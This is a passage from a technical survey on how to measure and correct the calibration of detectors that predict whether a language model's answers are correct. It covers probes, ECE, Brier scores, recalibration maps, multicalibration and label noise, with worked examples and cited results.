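Adjusting all the scores together does not solve the problem, because an adjustment based only on the score must treat all answers with the same score alike. When Chen and colleagues recalibrated the scores of LLaMA 7B on questions about composers, they removed nearly all the calibration loss, but the estimated grouping loss nearly doubled. One likely reason is that their method replaces ranges of scores with a single value, which gives more unlike answers the same score. Recalibrating separately within groups reduced the grouping loss to about a fifth of its original value. However, a group can still contain smaller groups that differ, and *Reasoning-Aware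 Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) notes that scores that are too high and too low can also cancel out within a single group.

### Three ways to arrive at 0.5

A detector output of 0.5 can describe very different situations. In one, the language model is guessing between two options. It assigns them about equal probability, so if someone repeats the question, it gives each about half the time.

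A detector can output 0.5 even when the model isn't guessing, because the detector's features carry little information. Suppose its only feature is the length of an answer, and length is unrelated to correctness. If the model consistently answers half of the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly, the best this detector can do is output 0.5 for every answer. A probe on the model's hidden states might separate the two halves almost perfectly.

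An output of 0.5 can also mean that the probe's training data contained nothing similar to the question. A probe fitted on English trivia will output some number for a question about Finnish contract law, but that number depends on weights that the trivia answers did little to constrain, so it could just as easily be 0.99. In a linear probe, an unusual hidden state can produce a weighted sum far from zero, which gives an output close to 0 or 1.

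A single probability isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because training and testing both depend on the share of correct answers, which may be one half in all three. Roth and colleagues illustrate the problem with rain. In one world, the chance of rain is one half every day. In another, God chose half of the days at random before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those days and stay dry on the rest. Records of dates and rain are not enough to tell which world we are in. But the three cases need different remedies. A guessing model needs a source to look up, poor features need replacing, and an unfamiliar kind of question needs labelled examples.

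An *ensemble* can help identify unfamiliar cases. The developer trains several probes on different random samples of the labelled answers and compares their outputs. If five probes give 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the training data constrain the output tightly. If they give 0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but each probe's output depends heavily on which answers were in its sample.

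A *Bayesian* probe does this with a formula. Instead of one set of weights, it has a probability distribution over weights, which narrows as labelled data accumulate. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, start from the standard result for linear regression, which gives the variance of a prediction for a new input $x$:

$$\text{variance} = x^{\top}\Sigma\,x + \sigma^2$$

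The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The term $x^{\top}\Sigma x$ is large when $x$ points in a direction that the training inputs rarely covered, and it quadruples when the length of $x$ doubles. Researchers call this uncertainty *epistemic* because more data can reduce it. The noise $\sigma^2$ represents *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce.

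For a probe that outputs a probability, the equivalent is to average the output over the plausible weights. Suppose the best single set of weights gives a sum of 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99. If uncertainty about the weights gives that sum a standard deviation of 5, the averaged output is only about 0.8. A developer can also report the spread next to the average, which would flag the question about Finnish law.

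There is less evidence that this improves detectors in practice. For each layer, Dakhmouche and colleagues fitted Bayesian regressions that predict the hidden state from the layer before, once on correct answers and once on wrong ones. They checked which regressions fitted a new answer better and combined the results into a single score. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU collection, the score's AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.829, compared with 0.650 for the model's highest token probability. But an ordinary regression on the raw hidden states also reached 0.829, so the gain came from the hidden states. The test gave Bayesian methods little opportunity to help, since the training and test questions both came from MMLU, and nearly 100,000 training examples leave little uncertainty about the weights.

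Neither method distinguishes a model that is guessing from a probe with poor features. In both cases, probes with plenty of training data will agree on 0.5. They will also agree on a wrong value if they share faulty labels or lack the same feature. Checking whether the model's sampled answers agree is a better test for guessing.

### Belief or difficulty?

Researchers disagree about what a successful probe detects. Some think a language model internally represents whether what it writes is true, and that the probe reads that representation. Others think the probe mainly recognises hard questions, much as a teacher can predict which exam questions a class will get wrong without seeing any answers.

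*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) summarises the work behind the first view. Marks and Tegmark reported that true and false statements are linearly separated in the space of hidden states. Orgad and colleagues found that the truth signal is concentrated in the answer's tokens, and that a model may encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one. A detector that measured only the question's difficulty would not need to depend on those tokens.

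The best argument for the difficulty view is that a detector can test well just by recognising hard questions. If a model gets nine of ten answers right on an easy question and three of ten on a hard one, a detector that outputs 0.9 for every answer to the first and 0.3 for every answer to the second is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81. Yet it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Some results in the previous section also fit this view. Srey and colleagues could predict a model's errors about equally well from the hidden states of a different, smaller model, which can't contain the first model's beliefs.

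*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) expresses the distinction mathematically by splitting a confidence score's error into two parts. The first is how far the score is off on average for each problem. The second is how far the score's changes within a problem differ from the changes in the chance of success, and calibration does not constrain this part.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested the two views on Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs the same layers four times for every token. The model answered artificial logic questions about whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. Kirin's probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, and Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then.

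On about 600 questions, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, while token probability was close to chance at 0.515. Much of that advantage disappeared when Kirin took difficulty into account. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, reached 0.681, and the probe reached 0.683. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the true gain could be zero.

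Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so difficulty was the same within each pair. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). The combination of token probabilities and question features did so in 52%. So on these questions, the probe detected something besides difficulty.

However, the probe may not have detected a belief about the answer. In most pairs, the wrong answer also reached its conclusion sooner. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, which suggests that it detected signs of haste in the reasoning. A simple classifier that used only the words of the question and the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, with 75%. People who hold the belief view can reply that information in the text may also be in the model, and that rushing may reflect the model's state. But the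 experiment gives no reason to prefer that explanation.

The result also rests on one model and one kind of question. The probe ranked 53% of the pairs correctly on grade-school mathematics and 57% on a sister model of Ouro-RLTT, and both intervals include chance. Kirin also tried to make the model more accurate by adding directions from earlier probes to its hidden states, but this did not work consistently. The paper does not claim that the model itself uses the information.

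Which view is right does not affect calibration, which depends only on the share of correct answers. It does matter when someone uses the probe to choose between several answers to one question. A probe that only detects hard questions cannot help with that choice, but it can still identify the questions that a person should answer instead.

### When a conversation changes the answer

Another way to keep the question fixed is to follow it through a conversation. Tran fitted a linear probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to 200 trivia questions and froze the probe's weights. In the next turn, the user asked again, agreed, argued for a wrong answer or supplied the correct one. Tran compared the frozen probe with three other signals, including *P(True)*, the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

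The four signals moved in different directions on the same conversations.

| Signal | Average change when the user asks again | AUROC, first answer | AUROC after the user argues for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token probability, adjusted for length | +0.14 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Frozen probe | +0.15 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

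The probe's AUROC figures are for questions left out of the fitting, while its average change is for questions used in it.

Asking again did not correct any of the 81 wrong first answers, but the probe's output for them rose by 0.38 on average. That figure is inflated because the probe had fitted its training answers perfectly, so its outputs for the wrong ones started near 0 and could only rise. On held-out questions the rise was still 0.32, more than for any of the probes that Tran trained on randomly shuffled labels. The output also rose when the model switched to the correct answer, and it fell when the user talked the model out of a correct one. Tran concludes that on this model the probe follows the answer the model keeps, rather than whether that answer is true.

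This is stronger evidence against the view that the detector's probability measures truth than against the view that it measures the model's belief. People can become surer of a mistake by repeating it, and perhaps something similar happens in the model. But P(True), which is obtained by asking the model whether an answer is true, rose by only 0.012 on the same answers. If both numbers measured the same belief, they should have moved together.

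The probe's probability also means something different after the user argues for a wrong answer. Its expected calibration error on held-out questions rose from 12 to 26 percentage points. The probe was fitted to first answers, which are a different class from answers given under pressure from a user.

Tran found these patterns by exploring the data after one preregistered prediction failed and another was inconclusive. The rise on repeated wrong answers also appeared on held-out questions for Llama 3 8B. It did not replicate on four other models, although their probes still ranked first answers well.

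## How is a detector's calibration checked and corrected?

Tran's probe has a calibration error of 26 points. How serious this is depends on how researchers compute the error, how much of it could be due to chance, and whether a simple correction would remove it. To find out, a developer needs labelled answers that were not used to train the detector.

### Measuring calibration on a small table

Suppose a developer runs a detector on 1,000 labelled answers, 700 of which are correct. For simplicity, the detector has only five possible outputs and assigns each one to 200 answers.

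| Output | Correct, out of 200 | Share correct | Output minus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 90 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 0.50 | 130 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 0.80 | 120 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 0.90 | 170 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 0.99 | 190 | 0.95 | +0.04 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the share of answers that are correct against the detector's output. For a calibrated detector, all the points lie on the diagonal. Here the two lowest outputs are too low, since their points lie above the diagonal, and the other three are too high, since their points lie below it.

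The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers at each point:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert s_k - o_k\rvert$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $s_k$ is the detector's output for the group and $o_k$ is the share of the group's answers that are correct. The five gaps average 0.138, or 13.8 percentage points. Real detectors rarely give two answers the same output, so developers sort the outputs into bins and use the average output in each. Ten or fifteen bins of equal width are common. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) also describes a version in which every bin holds the same number of answers.

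The Brier score is 0.204 for this detector. It splits into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(s_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o\,(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The base rate $\bar o$ is 0.7. The reliability term is the same quantity as the calibration loss in the previous section, so a smaller value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' shares of correct answers spread around the base rate, and a larger value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no detector can change it.

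The split is useful for comparing this detector with one that outputs 0.7 for every answer.

| Measure | Five-output detector | Constant 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.138 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.026 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.032 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.5 |

The five-output detector ranks answers fairly well, but its Brier score is barely better than the constant detector's because miscalibration cancels 0.026 of the 0.032 improvement from resolution. If the developer could correct the outputs without losing resolution, the score would fall to 0.178.

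The *calibration slope* measures whether the outputs are too extreme. It uses *log-odds*, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turn 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.2 and 0.99 into 4.6. In a linear probe, the log-odds are just the weighted sum $w^{\top}h + b$. The developer fits the line

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = a + b \cdot \operatorname{logit}(s)$$

to the labelled answers by minimizing log loss. A calibrated detector has a slope $b$ of 1 and an intercept $a$ of 0. The five-output detector has a slope of 0.47 and an intercept of 0.39, so its log-odds are about twice as far apart as they should be. Overfitting typically produces a slope below 1. A slope above 1 means the outputs are too timid.

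### How much of the error is chance?

ECE can never be negative, and random variation in the labels almost always pushes it above zero. In a bin of $m$ answers with a true share correct of $p$, the observed share typically misses $p$ by about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

Even a perfectly calibrated detector will appear miscalibrated on a small test set. If its outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it is tested on 200 answers in ten bins, each bin has about 20 answers. The typical gap between the predicted and observed rates is then 0.09 in the bins near 0.5 and 0.04 in the bins at either end. The average over all ten is about 0.07, so the detector would appear to be off by 7 percentage points. Reducing that to about 2 points takes 2,000 answers, because the noise falls with the square root of the sample size. On 200 answers, the difference between an ECE of 6 points and one of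 8 is therefore no reason to prefer one detector over another.

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. If one bin covered both the 0.50 and the 0.80 group in the table, its average output would be 0.65 and its share correct 0.625. The two groups' gaps of 0.15 and 0.20 are in opposite directions, so they would mostly cancel, leaving a gap of 0.025. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that every method based on bins faces this trade-off, and recommends the *Kuiper statistic*, which needs no bins.

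To compute it, the developer sorts the answers by output and keeps a running total of label minus output, divided by $N$. The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of this total minus the lowest, counting the zero at the start:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{j}(y_i - s_i), \qquad K = \max_{0\le j\le N} C_j - \min_{0\le j\le N} C_j$$

In the example, 40 of the 200 answers with an output of 0.20 should be correct, but 90 are, which adds 50 to the running total. The next group adds 30, and the last three subtract 40, 10 and 8. The running total is therefore 50, 80, 40, 30 and then 22, so $K$ is 80/1,000, or 0.08. $K$ is always the largest total error over any single range of outputs, in this case outputs up to 0.50. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) calls the same quantity ECCE-R. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also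 lists the closely related Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which uses the running total's largest distance from zero.

The Kuiper statistic has a known noise level:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i s_i(1-s_i)}$$

For a perfectly calibrated detector, $K$ averages at most about 1.6 times $\sigma$. In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.0116 and $K$ is 6.9 times as large, which would almost never happen by chance. If the developer had labelled only 100 answers and found the same shares, $K$ would still be 0.08, but it would be only 2.2 times $\sigma$, which is weak evidence of any miscalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses $K$ to estimate how large the miscalibration is and $K/\sigma$ to measure how strong the evidence for it is.

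### The best-calibrated score can be almost useless

The constant detector is an extreme case, but real scores can come close to it. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods of detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported content) on 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). Each method produces a score that estimates the probability of an error, without training on labelled answers.

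| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation (the model rates its own claims) | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Sampling agreement over five answers | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment (a small classifier checks claims against a text) | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy over five answers | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Another model as judge | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Checking claims against retrieved documents | 0.454 | 0.510 |

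Choosing a method by ECE alone would favor semantic entropy, which has by far the lowest ECE but is only slightly better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Self-evaluation ranks answers best, but its ECE is 39 points.

The figure of 0.083 should also be read with caution. Three methods, including semantic entropy, gave slightly higher error scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, so Cherif replaced each of their scores $s$ with $1-s$, choosing the direction after seeing which one worked. This changes both calibration and ranking, although the paper states that it affects neither. It turns an AUROC of 0.473 into 0.527 and a well-calibrated 0.2 into a badly calibrated 0.8.

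Pooling the datasets can also hide poor calibration on each one. The models got 93% of the answers wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 74% on questions from Google searches, and 2.5% on multiple-choice science questions. A detector that gave every answer a 56.5% chance of being wrong, the overall error rate, would have an ECE of 0 on the pooled answers but would be far off on all three datasets.

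The high expected calibration error (ECE) of the better methods is a smaller problem than it looks, because a developer who knows the actual error rates can use them to convert the scores into better probabilities. For example, where sampling agreement implied an error probability between 5% and 20%, the actual error rates ranged from 39% to 69%. However, converting a single score this way cannot add information that the score lacks.

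### Correcting the outputs with a map

A *recalibration map* is a function that converts the detector's raw output into a better-calibrated probability. The four common kinds differ mainly in how flexible they are.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature $T$:

$$g(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every output towards 0.5. An output of exactly 0.5 doesn't change at any temperature, so temperature scaling can't correct a detector whose probabilities are consistently too low or too high.

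*Platt scaling* adds an intercept:

$$g(s) = \sigma\big(a + b\operatorname{logit}(s)\big)$$

This is the same line that is fitted to measure the calibration slope, so a developer who has measured the slope and intercept has already fitted the map. John Platt devised the method in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities.

*Beta calibration* has three numbers and allows a different correction at each end of the scale:

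$$g(s) = \sigma\big(a + b_1 \ln s - b_2 \ln(1-s)\big)$$

The term $\ln s$ matters most near 0 and $\ln(1-s)$ near 1. If $b_1 = b_2$, the formula turns back into Platt scaling.

*Isotonic regression* assumes no formula. It finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the labelled answers. It is also the easiest method to fit by hand. The developer lists the share of correct answers for each output, from the lowest output to the highest: 0.45, 0.65, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95. Because the share falls from 0.65 to 0.60, the developer merges those two groups, which together have 250 correct answers out of 400, or 0.625. The sequence is now 0.45, 0.625, 0.625, 0.85, 0.95, which never decreases, so the fit is finished. If the merged group's share had been lower than that of the group before it, the developer would have merged those too.

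The other three maps need a computer or some patience. Here they are, fitted to the same 1,000 answers by minimizing log loss.

| Raw output | Share correct | Temperature ($T$ = 1.83) | Platt | Beta | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.625 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
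| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ECE on these answers: 0.138 | | 0.094 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0 |

Temperature scaling helps least because this detector needs an intercept, which temperature scaling lacks. Beta calibration's third parameter improves calibration very little here. Isotonic regression appears perfectly calibrated because it sets its probabilities to the shares observed in the same answers used to compute the ECE.

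Temperature, Platt and beta maps normally leave AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on which of two answers has the higher score, and a strictly increasing map keeps every pair in order. A Platt map with a negative slope would reverse every pair, which is the right correction for a score that ranks answers in reverse, like those in HalluScan. Isotonic regression can change AUROC because it creates ties, each of which counts as half a correctly ordered pair. In the example, merging two groups that were in the wrong order raises AUROC from 0.729 to 0.733, but on new answers ties can just as easily lower it slightly. A strictly increasing map also leaves the choice of the best 300 answers to recheck unchanged, but it changes which answers clear a fixed cutoff such as 0.9.

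### Why the map needs its own labels

The map has to be fitted on answers that were not used to train the detector. If the detector has overfitted, nearly all the training answers it scores at 0.99 are correct. A Platt map fitted on the training answers would then not make the outputs less extreme, and might even make them more extreme, although perhaps only 85% of new answers scored at 0.99 are correct.

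Testing the corrected detector requires another set of labels, for the reason the isotonic column illustrates. When labels are scarce, *cross-validation* lets the developer use the same ones for both training and testing. The developer splits the answers into five parts, trains a probe on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this with each part held out in turn, so that every answer is scored by a probe that was not trained on it. All answers to the same question should go into the same part. Otherwise the probe can recognise questions from its training data and seem to do better than it will in use.

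More flexible maps need more labels. With the 1,000 answers in the example, the 95% interval around the slope of 0.47 is about ±0.09. With 100 answers it would be ±0.27, which is wide but still enough to show that the outputs are too extreme. Isotonic regression estimates each level separately. Its estimate of 0.45 is based on 200 answers and has an interval of ±0.07, which would widen to ±0.22 with only 20 answers. A few hundred labels are therefore reasonable for temperature or Platt scaling, while isotonic regression usually needs a thousand or more. Any map is reliable only to the extent that the labeled answers resemble those it is later applied to.

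### Calibration within groups

A single map can't help with the earlier example in which every answer scored 0.8, although 95% of those about well-known people were right and only 65% of those about little-known people. *Multicalibration* demands more. For every group $G$ on a list, and every output $v$,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = v,\ \text{answer in } G) \approx v$$

The groups may overlap. For example, an answer can be about a little-known person, about France, and unusually long, and the condition should hold in all three groups. Fitting a separate map for each group leaves open which map to use for such an answer.

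The standard algorithm corrects one patch at a time, where a patch is the set of answers in one group with one output. It finds the patch where size times the squared gap between the output and the observed share correct is largest, replaces the output there with that share, and repeats until every remaining error is below a tolerance $\alpha$. In the example, it would change 0.8 to 0.65 for the little-known people. That patch has half of the answers and a gap of 0.15, so the Brier score falls by $0.5 \times 0.15^2 = 0.01125$. Correcting the other half from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the score by the same amount, so the two corrections together take it from 0.16 to 0.1375. Each correction can create new errors in an overlapping group, so the procedure has to repeat. But every correction lowers the Brier score on the labelled answers, so the procedure eventually stops. *Multicalibration for Confidence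 Scoring in LLMs* (2024), which brought the method to language models, gives a limit of $4/\alpha^2$ rounds.

That guarantee applies only to the labelled answers, not to new ones. Small patches overfit to the labelled answers, and this paper's results support starting with a simple map. The figures are Brier scores on held-out answers, averaged over four language models.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA |
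|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.305 | 0.280 |
| One slope and intercept for all answers | 0.228 | 0.201 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 0.252 | 0.208 |
| Improved multicalibration algorithm | 0.225 | 0.197 |

The original algorithm did worse than a single line fitted to all the data. The improved version corrects larger sets of outputs, such as all those scoring below a threshold rather than only those with one exact score. It fits a slope and intercept in each set instead of a constant, and stops when further corrections no longer improve results on a separate validation set. It did only slightly better than the single line overall, but the advantage was clearer within some topics. In computer science, the average squared calibration error was 0.082 for the raw score, 0.037 with the single line and 0.025 with the improved algorithm.

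In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied multicalibration to many hallucination scores. They converted each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, used a clustering algorithm to sort these into overlapping groups, and fit the corrections on 80% of the data. The Brier score of P(True) improved from 0.247 to 0.182 on TriviaQA answers from Mistral 7B, and from 0.385 to 0.198 on HaluEval, a set of summaries. Scores that were already good had little to gain. One of these, obtained by asking a model whether a text contradicts its source, got slightly worse on the fact-checking set FEVER, going from 0.058 to 0.063.

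The largest improvement in the study by Valentin and colleagues was in the score for whether an answer contradicts itself, whose Brier score on TriviaQA fell from 0.644 to 0.2125. About 69% of the answers were correct, so a constant output of 0.69 would have achieved 0.214, which means calibration turned a badly misleading score into an almost uninformative one. The study compared calibrated scores with uncalibrated ones, and did not test whether Platt scaling would have done as well. Combining the scores helped more. A logistic regression on the log-odds of all of them reached a Brier score of 0.111 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.143 for the best single score, which needs ten extra samples.

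The more recent *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* seeks to improve the groups by adding some based on how the model reasoned. Another language model reads the reasoning and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. These groups can reveal miscalibration that topics alone miss. Among computer-security answers with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were right. But only 50.0% were right when the reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The figures imply that these two groups had just 34 and 53 answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a 40-point difference is too large to be due to chance.

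The table gives held-out Brier scores for Qwen3-8B, with a constant output at the base rate added for comparison.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Raw score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One map for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
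| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the raw score, P(True), hardly beats a constant prediction even after correction. Most of the improvement from the groups there must therefore be in resolution, meaning that they act as extra features that separate right answers from wrong ones. A detector trained on the same features might improve as much.

Adding a group can make the corrected outputs worse. The same paper constructs a case with three equally common kinds of answer, which are right 100%, 0% and 60% of the time and have outputs of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two kinds, the algorithm corrects their outputs to 1 and 0 and leaves the third at 0.2. If a second group contains all answers, the most valuable correction is to raise every output of 0.2 to 0.8, the share of those answers that are right. All three kinds then have an output of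 0.8. With the loose tolerance in the example, the algorithm stops there, with a much worse result than it gets from the first group alone.

Choosing groups by hand also takes a lot of work. Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, instead train small decision trees on an answer's features and current score, which identify the miscalibrated regions automatically. In live tests at Meta, this method significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Those are production models of the kind that rank content or choose advertisements, and they have far more data than most detectors will have.

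*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses the same algorithm on language models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. These judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers from their own model family, and the paper treats each bias as miscalibration within a group. The method had a lower group error than the single-map methods in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. It also raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average, whereas a single increasing map can raise accuracy only by moving the cutoff. Giving the algorithm data on which answers were longer, instead of having it infer this, roughly halved the remaining length bias on three large datasets. The gains over other methods were smallest on the two smallest datasets.

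A developer with few labels may get better results without a separate multicalibration step. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier benchmark results in which isotonic regression sometimes calibrated probabilities within groups better than setting data aside for that step.

### When the labels are wrong

Every method so far treats the labels as the truth. Suppose that a grader marks 5% of correct answers as wrong and 10% of wrong answers as correct, whatever the detector's output. If the true share of correct answers at some output is $q$, the share that the grader labels correct is

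$$r = 0.95\,q + 0.10\,(1-q) = 0.10 + 0.85\,q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{r - 0.10}{0.85}$$

A detector calibrated to these labels reports $r$. When it outputs 0.9, the true rate is $0.8/0.85$, or about 0.94.

| Detector's output | True share correct |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 |

Label errors push the detector's probabilities towards the middle. The grader rejects 5% of correct answers, so a detector calibrated to the grader's labels never outputs more than 0.95. Comparing averages would not reveal the problem. If 70% of the answers are correct, the grader labels 69.5% as correct, which is almost the same.

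The developer can correct the detector's probabilities for the grader's mistakes if the grader's two error rates are known, but small errors in those rates matter a great deal for probabilities near 1. If the grader rejects 1% of correct answers instead of 5%, an output of 0.9 means a true rate of 0.90. If it rejects 10%, the same output means a true rate of 1.00. The rate at which the grader passes wrong answers matters much less there, because few answers at that level are wrong. An audit therefore has to be large and count the two kinds of mistake separately. The human check by Srey and colleagues, with 100 answers per dataset, is reassuring about Gemini's grades but too small to estimate the error rates precisely enough for this correction.

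The assumption that the grader's mistakes don't depend on the detector's output may also fail. A grader that is a language model can share a misconception with the model it grades, and the detector is likely to rate those errors highly too. Suppose that, among answers with an output of 0.9, the grader passes 90% overall, including 95% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. If $q$ is the fraction that are right, then $0.9 = 0.95q + 0.5(1-q)$, which gives a true rate of 0.89. The detector is slightly too confident, and the standard correction to 0.94 would make it worse.

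Some questions have no single right label. If 60 of 100 careful readers accept a summary as accurate, a majority vote records it as correct, and a detector trained on such votes learns to output a probability near 1. Dogah (2026) measured this effect in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, using classifiers for images and for pairs of sentences, on datasets with about 50 or 100 human judgements per item. In all nine settings, temperature scaling fitted to single labels gave a worse Brier score against the spread of human judgements than scaling fitted to the judgements themselves. On average, the score was worse by only 0.003 for images but by 0.079 for sentences, where people disagree more. Isotonic regression had the same problem. The language models in the study were small and old, and on one set of sentences they were right only about half the time, so the size of the effect may not carry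 over to current detectors. Developers can correct the problem by collecting several judgements for each answer and fitting the calibration map to the share of people who accept it, which is simple but expensive.

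## Is a detector better calibrated than the model's own confidence?

A detector is usually better calibrated than the model's stated confidence when the questions resemble the detector's training data, and the gap can be large. But developers fit the detector to thousands of labelled answers and normally use the stated confidence without correcting it. When researchers recalibrate the stated confidence on the same labels, it can match the detector's calibration on familiar questions, though it is often worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. On very easy questions, even the uncorrected confidence can be better calibrated than the detector.

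### Models that judge other models' answers

Radharapu and colleagues made this comparison on judges, which are language models that read a question and two responses, reason in writing, and pick the better response. In the PPE Correctness collection, which covers subjects such as mathematics, science and coding, one pick is objectively correct. In PPE Preference, a pick counts as correct if it matches a person's choice.

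The researchers trained their probe on 2,000 judgements from each collection. The probe takes a weighted sum of the hidden state from a middle layer at the judge's last token, and clips the result to the range 0 to 1 instead of applying $\sigma$. They compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, and with sampling agreement, defined here as the share of ten runs that gave the most common verdict. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for Llama 70B.

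| Test set | Judge's accuracy | Stated confidence | Sampling agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 60% to 75%, by subject | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE Preference | 66% | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 64% | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 89% | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The paper tests five other dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Across all six models, ECE on PPE Correctness ranged from 0.018 to 0.075 for the probe and from 0.074 to 0.213 for stated confidence. On PPE Preference, sampling agreement did slightly better than the probe for the two judges based on Qwen 32B, but used ten times as much computation.

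The probe was not trained on JudgeBench or RewardBench. It had the lowest ECE on JudgeBench for all six judges, but on RewardBench its ECE was higher than that of stated confidence for all six. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the questions. The judges are right much more often on RewardBench, so their stated confidence, which is always high, happens to be about right there, while the probe's more cautious probabilities are too low.

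The figures for J1 Llama 8B, a Llama model fine-tuned as a judge, fit this explanation well. Its accuracy was 55% on JudgeBench and 84% on RewardBench, and the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.263 and 0.007, respectively. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 81% on JudgeBench and about 84% on RewardBench. If the judge was overconfident throughout on JudgeBench, as is typical of these judges, its average confidence there was about 81%, so it rose by only about 3 points between the benchmarks while accuracy rose by about 30. The probe's ECE on RewardBench was 0.190. If its outputs were too low throughout, they averaged about 65%, which is within the range of the judge's accuracy on the training collections.

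An experiment with the training loss supports the same conclusion. A probe trained with log loss on Llama 70B had an ECE of 0.218 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.062 for one trained on the Brier score. On RewardBench the order reversed, with 0.065 for log loss and 0.120 for Brier. Both losses are proper, so neither should favour inflated outputs given enough data. With only 4,000 labels, the log-loss probe probably overfitted and produced extreme outputs, which gave it a misleadingly low ECE on RewardBench for the same reason as stated confidence.

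Radharapu and colleagues suggest that underconfident probabilities suit medical or legal uses, where trusting a wrong verdict can cause serious harm. This is a weak reason to accept inaccurate probabilities, because a careful user can keep them accurate and raise the cutoff for trusting an answer.

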